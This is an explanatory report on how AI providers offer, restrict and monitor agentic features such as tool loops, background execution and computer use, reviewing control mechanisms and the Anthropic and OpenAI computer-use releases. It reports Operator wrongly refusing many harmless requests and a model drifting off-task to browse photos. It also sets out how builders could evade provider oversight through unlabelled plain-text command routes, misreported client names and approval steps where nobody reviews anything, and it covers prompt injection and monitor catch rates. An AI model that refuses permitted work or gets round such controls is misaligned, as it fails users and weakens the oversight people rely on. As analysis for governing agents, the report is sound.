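# How AI model providers decide which agentic features to offer, restrict or price

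## What does it mean to expose or withhold an agentic feature?

Model providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train large language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) and sell access to them. Some customers use the models through a chat window. Others, called application builders, are firms and individuals who put a provider's model inside their own products, such as a coding assistant or a travel service. Their software sends requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which returns the model's output.

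Providers use the same interface to sell components for building agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software, such as searching the web, running code or clicking through a form. The provider decides which components to offer, to whom, at what price and within what limits. How much a customer loses from these decisions depends on which parts of the agent the provider supplies.

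### One booking, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a traveller asks a travel app to find the cheapest direct train from Leeds to London on Friday that arrives before eleven, and to book one seat if it costs less than £80. The app's builder has written two functions, one that searches timetables and one that buys tickets. The exchange follows the sequence that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes for customers of its Claude models.

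1. The app sends a request to the API. It contains the traveller's message, the builder's instructions and a description of each function, with the arguments it takes.
2. The model's output comes back. Instead of prose it holds a tool call, a structured line that names the search function and fills in its arguments (Leeds, London, Friday, 11:00). A field labelled `stop_reason` has the value `tool_use`, the signal that a function is waiting to run.
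3. The app runs the search on its own machines and gets three trains, the cheapest at £64.
4. The app sends a second request, with everything so far plus the search result. The output is now a call to the buying function. The app buys the ticket and sends a third request containing the booking reference.
5. This time the output is an ordinary sentence confirming the booking, and the stop reason is `end_turn`. The app shows the sentence to the traveller and stops.

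That makes three requests and two tool calls for one message from the traveller. The agent loop is the code that repeats this cycle. While the stop reason is `tool_use`, it runs the function and sends back the result. Any other stop reason ends the loop, including a refusal or an output that has hit its length limit. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a plain message to the user ends the turn. That message may be a question, so the job may be unfinished when the turn ends. The rule doesn't set the number of rounds, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

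The model never touched the railway's systems. Anthropic says that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces text, and another program acts on that text.

### Who controls which layer

The provider decides which skills to train into the model, which is the set of learned numbers that turns input into output. The provider, or a cloud company that resells the model, also controls the API, which determines what a request may contain and how many requests a customer may send. The provider and the customer share control of the prompt. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server sets the order of the prompt's opening parts and writes the system message, which has the highest priority, while the customer's software supplies the instructions and the list of tools.

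The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent loop, holds memory and executes actions. In the train example, the builder wrote the harness, but builders can also use an existing one. For example, OpenAI publishes the code for Codex's command-line harness, and the address it sends requests to can be changed, so it works with any service that implements the same interface. The last layer is the application, which the builder controls. It includes what the traveller sees and the accounts behind it, such as the confirmation button, payment card and customer record. A provider can also own every layer, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, Claude Code.

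The travel app executed both of its functions itself, but tools can also run on the provider's servers, which is called hosted execution. Anthropic offers this for web search, page fetching and running code in a sandbox. A single request can then trigger several searches in a row on Anthropic's servers before the app receives anything. This server-side loop has an iteration limit. When the model reaches it, the response comes back with the stop reason `pause_turn`, and the customer can re-send the conversation to continue the work.

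In an intermediate arrangement, Anthropic defines a tool and the customer's software executes it. Anthropic does this for shell commands, file editing, memory, and control of a desktop or browser. Customers could write equivalents, but Anthropic says its published definitions work more reliably because it optimised the model on thousands of successful runs that used those exact definitions. If that is right, a customer's own version would work but fail more often, and the difference would come from training, which the customer cannot redo.

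### Four features that come apart

Computer use lets a model operate ordinary software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The travel app would then need no search function, because the model would receive a picture of the railway's website and return the coordinates of the button to press. The 2026 toolset in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming. The customer's application runs all of them in an environment the customer controls. This has been the arrangement since the first release in October 2024, which Willison (2024) summarised in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* as "You provide the computer." The provider mostly contributes the model's ability to turn a picture into a position on the screen. It can still offer that ability in one product and withhold it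 from another. *Computer use tool* lists the feature as unavailable in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosted agents.

An automatic tool loop is the cycle from the train example, run without a person intervening between rounds. The provider may host the loop, or the customer may write it.

Background execution lets a task continue even if the customer's connection drops. Normally the customer's software sends a request and keeps the connection open until the output arrives. OpenAI's guide to background mode describes an alternative in which the customer sets the `background` field to true and the task enters a queue on OpenAI's servers. The customer's software then checks the task's status every few seconds and can cancel it. Because this requires some storage, OpenAI keeps the response for roughly ten minutes, even for customers who have opted out of data retention.

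Long-running tasks are harder to classify because no single setting enables them. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, its context window, and every round of the loop adds more, so some part of the system has to shorten the record before it exceeds that limit. Bolin explains that in early versions of Codex, the harness did this by requesting a summary from the model and starting again from the summary. OpenAI later added a dedicated API function that returns a condensed, partly encrypted record. This moved the job from software that any builder could write to a service that OpenAI runs.

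Each of these features can exist without the others, though people often treat them as one. OpenAI's sample request for background mode is for "a very long novel about otters in space", which involves no tools. A coding agent can work for hours through short foreground requests. A person can also use the computer-use feature one click at a time.

A provider can withhold a feature in several ways. It can leave a skill out of the model or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can keep the skill but omit the tool from the API, or offer the tool but not host it. It can also forbid the use in its terms or charge more than customers can afford. A customer who loses a hosted loop can replace at least its outline with a short piece of code, but such code can't make a model read screenshots if the model lacks that skill.

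### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Autonomy is distinct from each of the four features. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can set it separately from capability. The paper's five levels are based on the user's role. In the train example, the model and tools are the same at every level, but the traveller's role changes. An operator runs the search and calls on the model to compare fares. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant answers questions, such as whether 10:50 leaves enough time, while the agent plans and acts. An approver is involved only when the agent pauses before payment. An observer can watch and intervene, but otherwise the agent gets the ticket on its own.

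Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that the two constrain each other in use. They reason that when people check an agent's work less often, they catch fewer errors, so the agent should be able to do less that is irreversible. An agent that buys non-refundable tickets all night, for example, can do much more damage than one that only watches timetables. Computer use mainly increases agency by widening what an agent can affect, whereas automatic loops and background execution mainly increase autonomy by reducing the need for anyone to be present.

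Users partly decide how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would have produced jumps. The data come from one company's coding product during a period of rapid change, so the exact figures will have dated. More important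 here, the same product with the same features served both people who read every step and people who read almost none.

Any line between human-paced and autonomous use is partly a convention. In this report, human-paced use means that a person reads and directs the work at each step or every few steps. Autonomous use means that the system takes many consequential steps without a person reviewing them. For example, travel software is human-paced when a person confirms a booking with a button, and autonomous when it books travel every week for 300 employees without anyone checking.

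### The net-shift test

An application builder can choose how autonomously its own product works. People often claim that this choice doesn't change the overall balance between autonomous and human-paced use, because customers who want autonomy will go to a competitor built on the same model. A model provider might be able to change that balance, because it supplies many competing builders at once.

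The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technology development, which means advancing technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes this as affecting their relative timing. For agents, it would mean holding back autonomous use while allowing human-paced assistance to go ahead.

Whether a given restriction does this is a question about three quantities. Let g be the share of autonomous use that the restriction removes at first. Let s be the share of that loss that customers recover, by rebuilding the feature or by switching to another supplier. Let a be the share of human-paced assistance lost as a side effect, once customers have adapted. Autonomous use ends up lower by g(1 − s), and so

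net shift = g(1 − s) − a.

A positive result means that autonomous use fell by a larger proportion than assistance did. In a hypothetical example, a restriction removes 600 of 1,000 autonomous tasks and 100 of 1,000 human-paced ones (g = 0.6, a = 0.1). If customers recover 30% of the lost autonomous tasks, 420 stay lost, and the net shift is 0.42 − 0.10 = +0.32. If they recover 90%, only 60 stay lost, and the net shift is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. In the second case, the restriction reduces assistance more than autonomous use, even though it initially removed 60% of autonomous tasks.

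The sign changes at s = 1 − a/g, which is about 0.83 for these numbers. A restriction that doesn't reduce assistance passes the test at any s below 1, though it may pass by very little. The loss a can even be negative if an approval rule turns autonomous bookings into human-paced ones instead of losing them.

The test compares proportions, so it does not measure the total amount of either kind of use. It also counts every autonomous task equally, though a provider worried about cyberattacks would care far more about some of the 600 than others. A restriction could fail the test and still be worth having if it stopped the worst cases.

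Most of the uncertainty is in s. Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of advanced encryption in the 1990s failed largely because algorithms and code were so portable. Agents have features from both lists, since training a leading model takes enormous facilities but the loop around it is ordinary code. This gives some reason to expect a lower s for restrictions on the model's skills than for restrictions on the loop.

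Recovery also takes time, and differential development concerns relative timing. If s starts at 0.3 and climbs to 0.9 over a year, the restriction in the example produces a positive shift until s passes 0.83 and a small negative one afterwards. Whether the months in between are worth the lost assistance depends on how people use them.

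## What can a provider see and stop when an agent runs on its model?

In the train example, the provider handled three requests and their outputs, and everything else happened on other people's machines. A provider that wants to restrict autonomous bookings has to rely on the contents of those requests and outputs, or on choices it makes before the requests arrive.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) records the controls that four vendors operate, based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own models, while Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock are cloud platforms that also resell models from other companies.

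### Control points from training to suspension

The earliest control a provider has is training the model to decline certain tasks, or to stop and ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and in Claude Code the model asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the pauses offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% sought approval before an action. This training reduces autonomy without any rule in the API. But it happens before any customer uses the model, and the model can't check who answers its questions. If the builder's software replies "yes, go ahead" every time, the model can't distinguish that from a careful user typing the same words.

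The provider decides which tools to offer and which endpoints, the addresses that accept a particular type of request. If it doesn't offer computer use on a model, a request that declares the computer tool fails. The provider sees which tools each request declares, so it can count how often each is declared, and it can withdraw one without changing the rest of the API. It can also check that the rounds of an agent's loop belong together. Ansari reports that Google's Gemini 3 models attach an encrypted signature to their function calls, and that Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. The signature lets Google confirm that the call came from its model and came back unchanged, but it doesn't show whether a person looked at the call in between.

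A provider can see the most when it runs the agent's tools itself. OpenAI's hosted shell and code interpreter run on OpenAI's infrastructure, so the company has the commands and their results and can stop a job partway through. When the tools run on the customer's machines, the provider gets only the result that the customer chooses to send back. Even a provider that hosts the tools can't see what happens to finished work, such as whether an agent's report goes to an analyst or straight into an automatic mailing.

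A provider knows from its accounts who is paying, and it can open a model to one organisation or project and refuse another. Google asks customers to consent to extra terms before they use certain advanced models, and Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances. But the account belongs to the builder, and the provider may know nothing about the people who use the builder's product. The same access key can also serve both a chat window and an unattended job, so the provider can't tell from the key alone which one is running.

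A quota caps how many requests, or how much text, an account may send in a given period. The provider can apply one without knowing the content, so quotas are cheap to run. But a quota can't distinguish ten thousand travellers asking one question each from one agent sending ten thousand requests to compare fares across Europe.

Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. According to Ansari, the four vendors run them quite differently. Anthropic applies its own on its servers. Google lets customers set a blocking threshold, or turn blocking off, for each of four categories of harm, but keeps a few other filters fixed. Amazon sells a configurable filter. OpenAI's free moderation service works only if the builder's software calls it. All of these check content, which usually doesn't show whether a person tapped a confirmation button.

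*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes another gap, which is that the violations organisations worry about often lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but the email may leak what the agent has just read. A filter that checks one step at a time would allow both. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it addresses firms that govern their own agents. A provider is slightly better placed than a step-by-step filter, because each request in an agent's loop normally includes the conversation so far. A classifier that processes the whole request can therefore take the database query into account when it checks the email. The provider loses this advantage if the job is split across providers. The paper gives the example of a financial firm with an advisory agent and a trading agent,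 each acting within its permissions, whose combined work crosses an information barrier. If the two agents ran on different companies' models, neither provider would have the full record.

A provider can later examine only the records it keeps. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but that approved customers can have their content excluded or choose zero retention. Under its standard arrangement, Google keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. For a few designated models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google keeps logs of prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. The records kept of a request to Claude can therefore depend on which company sold the access.

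A provider's last resort is to slow, suspend or terminate an account. Anthropic's usage policy sets out that escalation, though Ansari notes that the company doesn't publish its criteria in full. Suspension does little to separate one kind of use from another. Cutting off the travel app stops both the traveller who confirms every ticket and the company that books for 300 employees unattended. Ansari's main evidence on this point for OpenAI is the notice the company gives before it retires a model, and retirement affects every customer of that model at once. Neither suspension nor retirement reverses a purchase the agent has already made.

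### One purchase, three routes

How much a provider sees also depends on how the builder connects the model to outside systems. To let the agent buy the £64 ticket, the builder could use the provider's built-in computer tool on the railway's website, use its own two functions as in the original example, or declare no tools and write software that turns the model's plain text into actions.

| | Built-in computer tool | Customer-defined functions | Plain text |
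|---|---|---|---|
| What the request declares | The provider's own tool, under a fixed name | Two functions, with names and descriptions the builder wrote | No tools |
| Output that leads to the purchase | A left click at given coordinates | A call to `buy_ticket` with a train and a price | A short line such as "BUY 2" |
| What the builder sends back | A new screenshot | Whatever its code returns, perhaps only "ok" | Another ordinary message |
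| Stop reason | `tool_use` | `tool_use` | `end_turn` |
| Provider's narrowest switch | Withdraw the computer tool | Withdraw function calling | Withdraw text output |

With the built-in tool, the provider receives screenshots throughout the task, which show the page, the price and probably the confirmation. The provider can also attach safeguards to the tool. Ansari reports that Anthropic automatically runs classifiers on computer-use screenshots to catch prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. When a classifier detects an injection, it steers the model towards asking the user for confirmation. Customers can opt out of these checks. The provider still doesn't know whether the website is real or a test copy, or whether the traveller is watching.

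When a customer defines its own function, the provider sees the function's name, arguments and result, but not the code behind it. The customer chooses the name, so a function called `buy_ticket` could have been called `function_2`. Its code might pay immediately, put the ticket in a basket, or message the traveller and wait for an answer. The provider could withdraw function calling altogether, but this would badly harm simple assistants too, since a chatbot that looks up the weather uses the same feature.

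Builders may choose a route that is less visible to the provider without intending to evade anything. OpenAI documents three ways to do computer use: its built-in tool, a custom harness, and a harness in which the model writes code to drive the software. Ansari notes that OpenAI has trained its models for the code-writing method since GPT-5.4.

The plain-text route leaves no label. For example, the builder tells the model to answer with one of two words and a number, and a few lines of code turn "BUY 2" into a purchase. Each exchange looks like a chat. The provider can still check the text, and could build a classifier that looks for instructions defining a set of commands, but it would also flag quiz games, text adventures and people who like short answers. Models may well make more mistakes with an improvised format than with the tool calls they trained on. If so, builders stay on the visible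 routes because those are more reliable, since the provider has no way to close the plain-text one.

### How ready the controls are

Ansari sorts the controls into twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Each gets a rating from 1 to 4. A 1 means at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. A 2 means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration, a 3 means it needs five to ten years of research, and a 4 means the mechanism is only an idea so far.

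Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms get a 1, including all seven enforcement mechanisms. The other five are logging which parts of a model a request activates, proving that a model ran inside secure hardware, proving mathematically that a given model produced a given output, certifying each output through hardware, and metering the energy used by individual requests.

A technology can be rated 1 without having been used to govern agents. Rate limits qualify because vendors use them for billing and managing capacity. Ansari acknowledges that the rating covers the technology and leaves out how well it would work as governance.

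A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, scored seven of the mechanisms without seeing Ansari's ratings. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the others. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53, or 0.74 when weighted so that small disagreements count for less. With only seven items, one changed rating moves the weighted figure by about 0.13, so neither figure is very reliable. The second rater also worked from Ansari's descriptions of the mechanisms, so the exercise tests whether two people apply the scale alike but can't show whether the descriptions match the vendors' systems. Ansari based those descriptions on keyword searches of the documentation. These limits matter more for detailed claims about what each mechanism can do than for the undisputed claim that account controls, quotas and filters exist.

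Ansari's analysis of who could defeat each mechanism is the part of the paper most relevant to agents. It combines three levels of resources with four roles: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who serves it or integrates it into a product, the user, and the fine-tuner who modifies it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, seventeen are inadequate and three are partial.

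That result is less bad for providers than it sounds, because it is mostly about deployers leaving the platform. Ansari's main reason is that a state-level deployer would run the model on its own machines, out of reach of the provider's logs, filters and quotas. An application builder can't do that with a closed model because it doesn't have the weights, and an actor that leaves the platform has to find or steal another model first. One of the three partial ratings, for quotas, looks generous. Ansari argues that the deployer must still cross the platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a state with its own data centres wouldn't need to.

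The medium-resource deployer is a closer match for a competent software company that wants more autonomy than its provider would like. For this deployer, Ansari rates two mechanisms adequate: attestation in secure hardware, which none of the four vendors yet offers through its model API, and cryptographic signing of tool calls. Account licensing, quotas, sandboxing and suspension are rated partial, and output filters and action permissions inadequate. These ratings also cover firms that host models themselves, so a company that stays on the API probably faces somewhat stronger controls than the ratings suggest. Ansari was the only rater. The two adequate mechanisms wouldn't reduce autonomy, because attestation only establishes which model ran and signing only establishes that a tool call is genuine.

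### Who authorises a tool call

Ansari finds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls access to individual tools at the API. Both leave that to the application. A provider could instead keep a register of tools and decide which customers may use each one, so that the travel app could search for trains but not buy tickets. In Anthropic's support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect outside services to a model, permission applies to a whole server rather than to each use of a tool on it.

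A register of function names would be useless as long as builders can name functions as they please. Registering what the functions do would require access to the builders' code.

The vendors check the form of a tool call. With strict checking on, the API ensures that a call to `buy_ticket` contains a train and a price of the right type. It doesn't check that £64 is within the budget, or that anyone agreed to spend it. Ansari counts these format checks towards a mechanism called "agentic action permissions" and rates it a 1. That is defensible by the paper's own definition. But for the most part, providers can permit or forbid what agents do only where they run the tools themselves, and a reader could easily conclude from the rating that they already have this control more widely.

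Ansari claims that cloud platforms could impose action permissions and sandboxes on all the traffic they carry, because they own the software and machines on which the agents run. This is true of hosted agents, but a builder who runs the agent loop on its own servers sends the platform only requests to generate text and tool calls.

Kaptein and colleagues add that controlling permission for each tool separately wouldn't be enough. An agent that may read the database and send email could leak data, and ordinary access control can't distinguish a harmless combination of tools from a harmful one. They also consider human approval an incomplete solution, since a person facing too many requests may approve them all without reading. This matters for the distinction between assisted and autonomous use, because a builder could add an approval step to satisfy a provider, yet the person at that step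 might review nothing.

### Can a provider tell assisted use from autonomous use?

None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms measures whether a person reviewed an action. Anthropic has tried to estimate this from traffic. The study that measured turn lengths in Claude Code also drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, based on context that included the builder's instructions and the conversation so far. It also judged whether a human was involved and whether any safeguard was in place. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

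By this method, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

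The 73% estimate of human involvement could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there, so Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound. But it also says that an agent that looks autonomous at the API may have human review further downstream. The figure is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement visible in a request. The true share could be higher if many builders put confirmation buttons in their apps.

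A sample of tool calls gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If ten unattended jobs make 300 calls each and 1,000 assisted sessions make three each, half of the calls come from unattended jobs, although those jobs are only about 1% of the tasks. Anthropic can't correct for this because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

Some highly autonomous groups of calls scored low for risk. Calls that ran automatic health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and those that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patient records for people who had asked for them scored only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk. A restriction that reduced autonomous use evenly would therefore mostly affect routine tasks. Some of the alarming activity may also not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency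 trades in the sample took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Anthropic sees far more in Claude Code than in API traffic because it owns the Claude Code harness and can follow a session from start to finish. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. API traffic uses Anthropic's models too, but other companies own the harness, so Anthropic can't say how many sessions there were.

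### Signs of an absent human

The travel app could handle the model's call to `buy_ticket` in two ways. It could show a button on the traveller's phone and pay when the traveller taps it, or it could pay at once. Either way, the provider receives the same three requests with the same contents, and only the length of the pause before the third differs.

The length of that pause gives limited evidence of whether a person is involved. If the result arrives a fifth of a second after the call, nobody read the call and approved it. If it arrives ten minutes later, the app may have been waiting for a traveller, a slow website, or a timer that the builder added. A fast result doesn't prove that the whole task is autonomous, because the traveller may have approved all searches in advance and still be reading every fare. Total duration is also an unreliable measure of independence. Anthropic notes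 that a fast mode for one of its models produces output 2.5 times as quickly, and that agents which divide work among helpers finish sooner. An equally independent agent can therefore finish in less time than it would have a few months earlier.

A request late in a loop usually contains the earlier tool calls, so the provider can count an agent's steps from that request alone. If the builder replaces the history with a summary or moves parts of the job to new conversations, as good engineering often requires, the provider has to work out which requests belong together. A high count also doesn't show that the agent is running unattended. A developer who is reading along may set off forty file searches with one question, while an unattended program that emails a customer every Monday may need only one call.

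A provider can't reliably separate assisted from autonomous use by the name of the client program alone. Requests usually include that name, and a provider could use it to bill one program differently from another, but the sender fills in the field and can misreport it. Even accurate names wouldn't separate the two kinds of use. Claude Code, for example, has the same name whether users approve each action or have switched approval off.

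A provider also can't reliably tell from the messages whether a human is steering an agent. The API labels some text as coming from the user, but a program can write that text too. Anthropic found transcripts that contained human writing although no human was steering, for instance where an agent was moderating someone's message. A human can also be in control without writing anything, as in the version of the travel app with the button, where the traveller makes the important decision but the provider receives no message about it.

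The list of tools doesn't help much more. Safin and Balta describe two designs, a "supertool" and an "autonomous monitor". The supertool can change official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. The monitor scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings, with read-only access to its sources. A provider judging by the tools alone would worry about the supertool and overlook the monitor, even though only the monitor runs by itself.

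The harness contains the information that would settle most of these cases. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, the code that runs the loop, without running the agent. Inspecting the travel app's code this way would quickly reveal the button. But the builder holds that code, so a provider would have to require customers to share it as a condition of access, check that it matched what they ran, and do this again whenever they changed it. That might be feasible for a few hundred large customers, but it is hard to imagine for everyone with an API key.

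If a provider blocks traffic that shows these signs, its detector's accuracy affects whether the restriction passes the net-shift test. Here g is the share of autonomous tasks that the detector catches, and a is the share of human-paced tasks that it flags by mistake. With g = 0.6 and a = 0.1, the restriction still passes if builders recover 70% of the lost autonomous use, for example by adding pauses or splitting jobs (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.08). If the provider responds with a stricter threshold that catches 80% of autonomous tasks but also flags 30% of human-paced ones, the restriction fails at the same recovery rate (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.06). Most of the people blocked by mistake would probably be heavy users of assistance, because a developer who approves fifty steps an hour produces traffic much more like an agent's than a traveller with one question does.

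## Why was computer use released early but with restrictions?

Computer use is easier to restrict than a tool loop because it depends on a skill that the provider trains into the model. Anthropic and OpenAI released it within three months of each other, while it still made frequent mistakes. Anthropic first offered it to developers, who ran the tool on their own machines, while OpenAI first offered it to consumers, in a browser that OpenAI ran. This difference largely determined which safeguards each company could enforce.

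### Anthropic's public beta

Anthropic first released computer use on 22 October 2024, announcing it in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Developers could use the beta through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic called the feature experimental and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks, but companies such as DoorDash and Replit were already trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

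The model worked from screenshots, so it could miss brief notifications. It also couldn't yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic was filming its demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic built classifiers to detect when customers were using the feature and whether they were doing harm with it. The US elections were two weeks away, so the company also monitored election-related requests. It steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

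### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains the decision using the AI Safety Levels in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Models that could do more harm get higher levels, which require stricter safeguards.

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply the skills it already has. It doesn't fundamentally add to them.
2. The danger therefore depends on the model behind the tool. Anthropic assessed the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use and concluded that it still needed only Level 2 safeguards, which were already in place.
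3. Future models may need Level 3 or Level 4 safeguards because they present catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse.
4. Anthropic will have to deal with the feature's safety problems at some point. It is better to start on a Level 2 model than to add computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous one.

The argument assumes that the dangerous models will eventually have computer use. If Anthropic could leave the feature out of those models, it would have much less reason to practise on weaker ones. The argument also assumes that the lessons carry over, but a stronger model may resist the attacks that fooled a weaker one and fail in ways nobody could have observed earlier.

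Computer use seemed safer to release in 2024 partly because it worked poorly. Anthropic said the feature wasn't advanced enough, and couldn't operate at enough scale, to raise election risks above those of existing tools. In the same post, it predicted rapid improvement, so this reassurance would not last long.

### OpenAI's consumer preview

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to a limited group of users, whom it wanted to monitor closely before widening access. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes a model built on GPT-4o that used a browser to order groceries, make reservations and buy tickets. OpenAI also planned to offer the model through the API, but warned that this would create new routes of attack because developers could let the model control entire computers instead of just a browser.

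OpenAI released the API version of its computer-use model, *computer-use-preview*, in March 2025. According to the model's page, only customers in usage tiers 3 to 5 could use it. OpenAI moves customers up its tiers as they spend more, so new and small customers had no access. The model could process 8,192 tokens at once (tokens are the small units into which text and images are divided). A screenshot sent to Claude takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic. If OpenAI's model used a similar number, it could hold between four and eight screenshots, and the software running it had to discard old ones during longer tasks.

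In a May 2025 addendum to its o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) announced that Operator would move to a version of o3 while the API version would stay on GPT-4o, but gave no reason for the difference. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* reported that the new version remained a research preview for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. So for a time, OpenAI offered its better computer-use model only in a product where it controlled the browser and the harness.

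In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. Unlike the o3 version of Operator, ChatGPT agent had a terminal for running commands. Google released a preview of a Gemini 2.5 model for computer use that October.

OpenAI shut down its computer use preview model on 23 July 2026 after three months' notice, though it allows itself to retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, as the substitute. Moving computer use into a general-purpose model made it harder to restrict. OpenAI could limit a separate model to chosen customers without affecting anyone else. It can still withdraw the built-in tool from a general-purpose model, but a developer with a custom harness can keep sending screenshots and asking where to click.

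### Safeguards that need a person

OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. The agent could search for shoes and fill in the checkout page, but was supposed to ask before placing the order. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and barred it from buying or selling stocks. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A separate monitor paused the agent if it detected a prompt injection on the screen.

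OpenAI needed confirmations to guard against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and the model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

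If that estimate applies to the five serious errors, about one task in 200 would still end in a serious error. A company that books travel for 300 employees every week would then have one or two serious errors a week if a person answered each confirmation, and about 15 if its software approved everything. A sample of 100 tasks is too small for precise rates, but the example shows how much the protection depends on a person answering the confirmations.

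Watch mode is the clearest example of a safeguard that restricts autonomous use more than assisted use. Someone already reading their email alongside the agent is barely affected, while an unattended job on the same site stops. OpenAI can enforce this because it controls the interface, where it can detect signs that a person is present that are missing from API traffic.

Refusals are much less selective, because a wrongful refusal affects a person who wants help with one harmless form as much as it affects an automated service. On a standard test, Operator accepted only 55% of harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had made the first release especially cautious. In a later test on agent tasks, OpenAI measured wrongful refusals at 30% for the original Operator and 13% for the o3 version.

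Developers who use the API decide whether their products ask for confirmation. Anthropic advises them to have a human confirm financial transactions, agreements to terms of service and other decisions with real consequences. It also recommends running the tool in an isolated virtual machine, withholding login details and limiting which websites the agent can visit. The 2026 tool makes confirmation slightly harder to implement because it can return several actions at once. Anthropic warns developers to check before each action, since one batch may complete a multistep operation.

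Anthropic's injection classifiers are a stronger measure because they run by default. But users can opt out, and Anthropic's example of a reason to do so is a use "without a human in the loop". The opt-out therefore suits the autonomous uses that the classifiers would otherwise interrupt most.

### How much prompt injection gets through

OpenAI published test results for both versions of Operator. "Red-team" attempts are attacks by testers whom OpenAI engaged to find weaknesses.

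| Safeguard | Test set | GPT-4o version, January 2025 | o3 version, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks before a risky action | 607 tasks in 20 categories | 92% of the times it should | 94% |
| Model refuses high-risk tasks | Synthetic tasks | 94% | No figure published |
| Model is susceptible to an injection | 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions | 23% | 20% |
| Monitor catches an injection | 77 red-team attempts | 99% | Same monitor |
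| Monitor flags a harmless screen | 13,704 screens | 0.3% | Same monitor |

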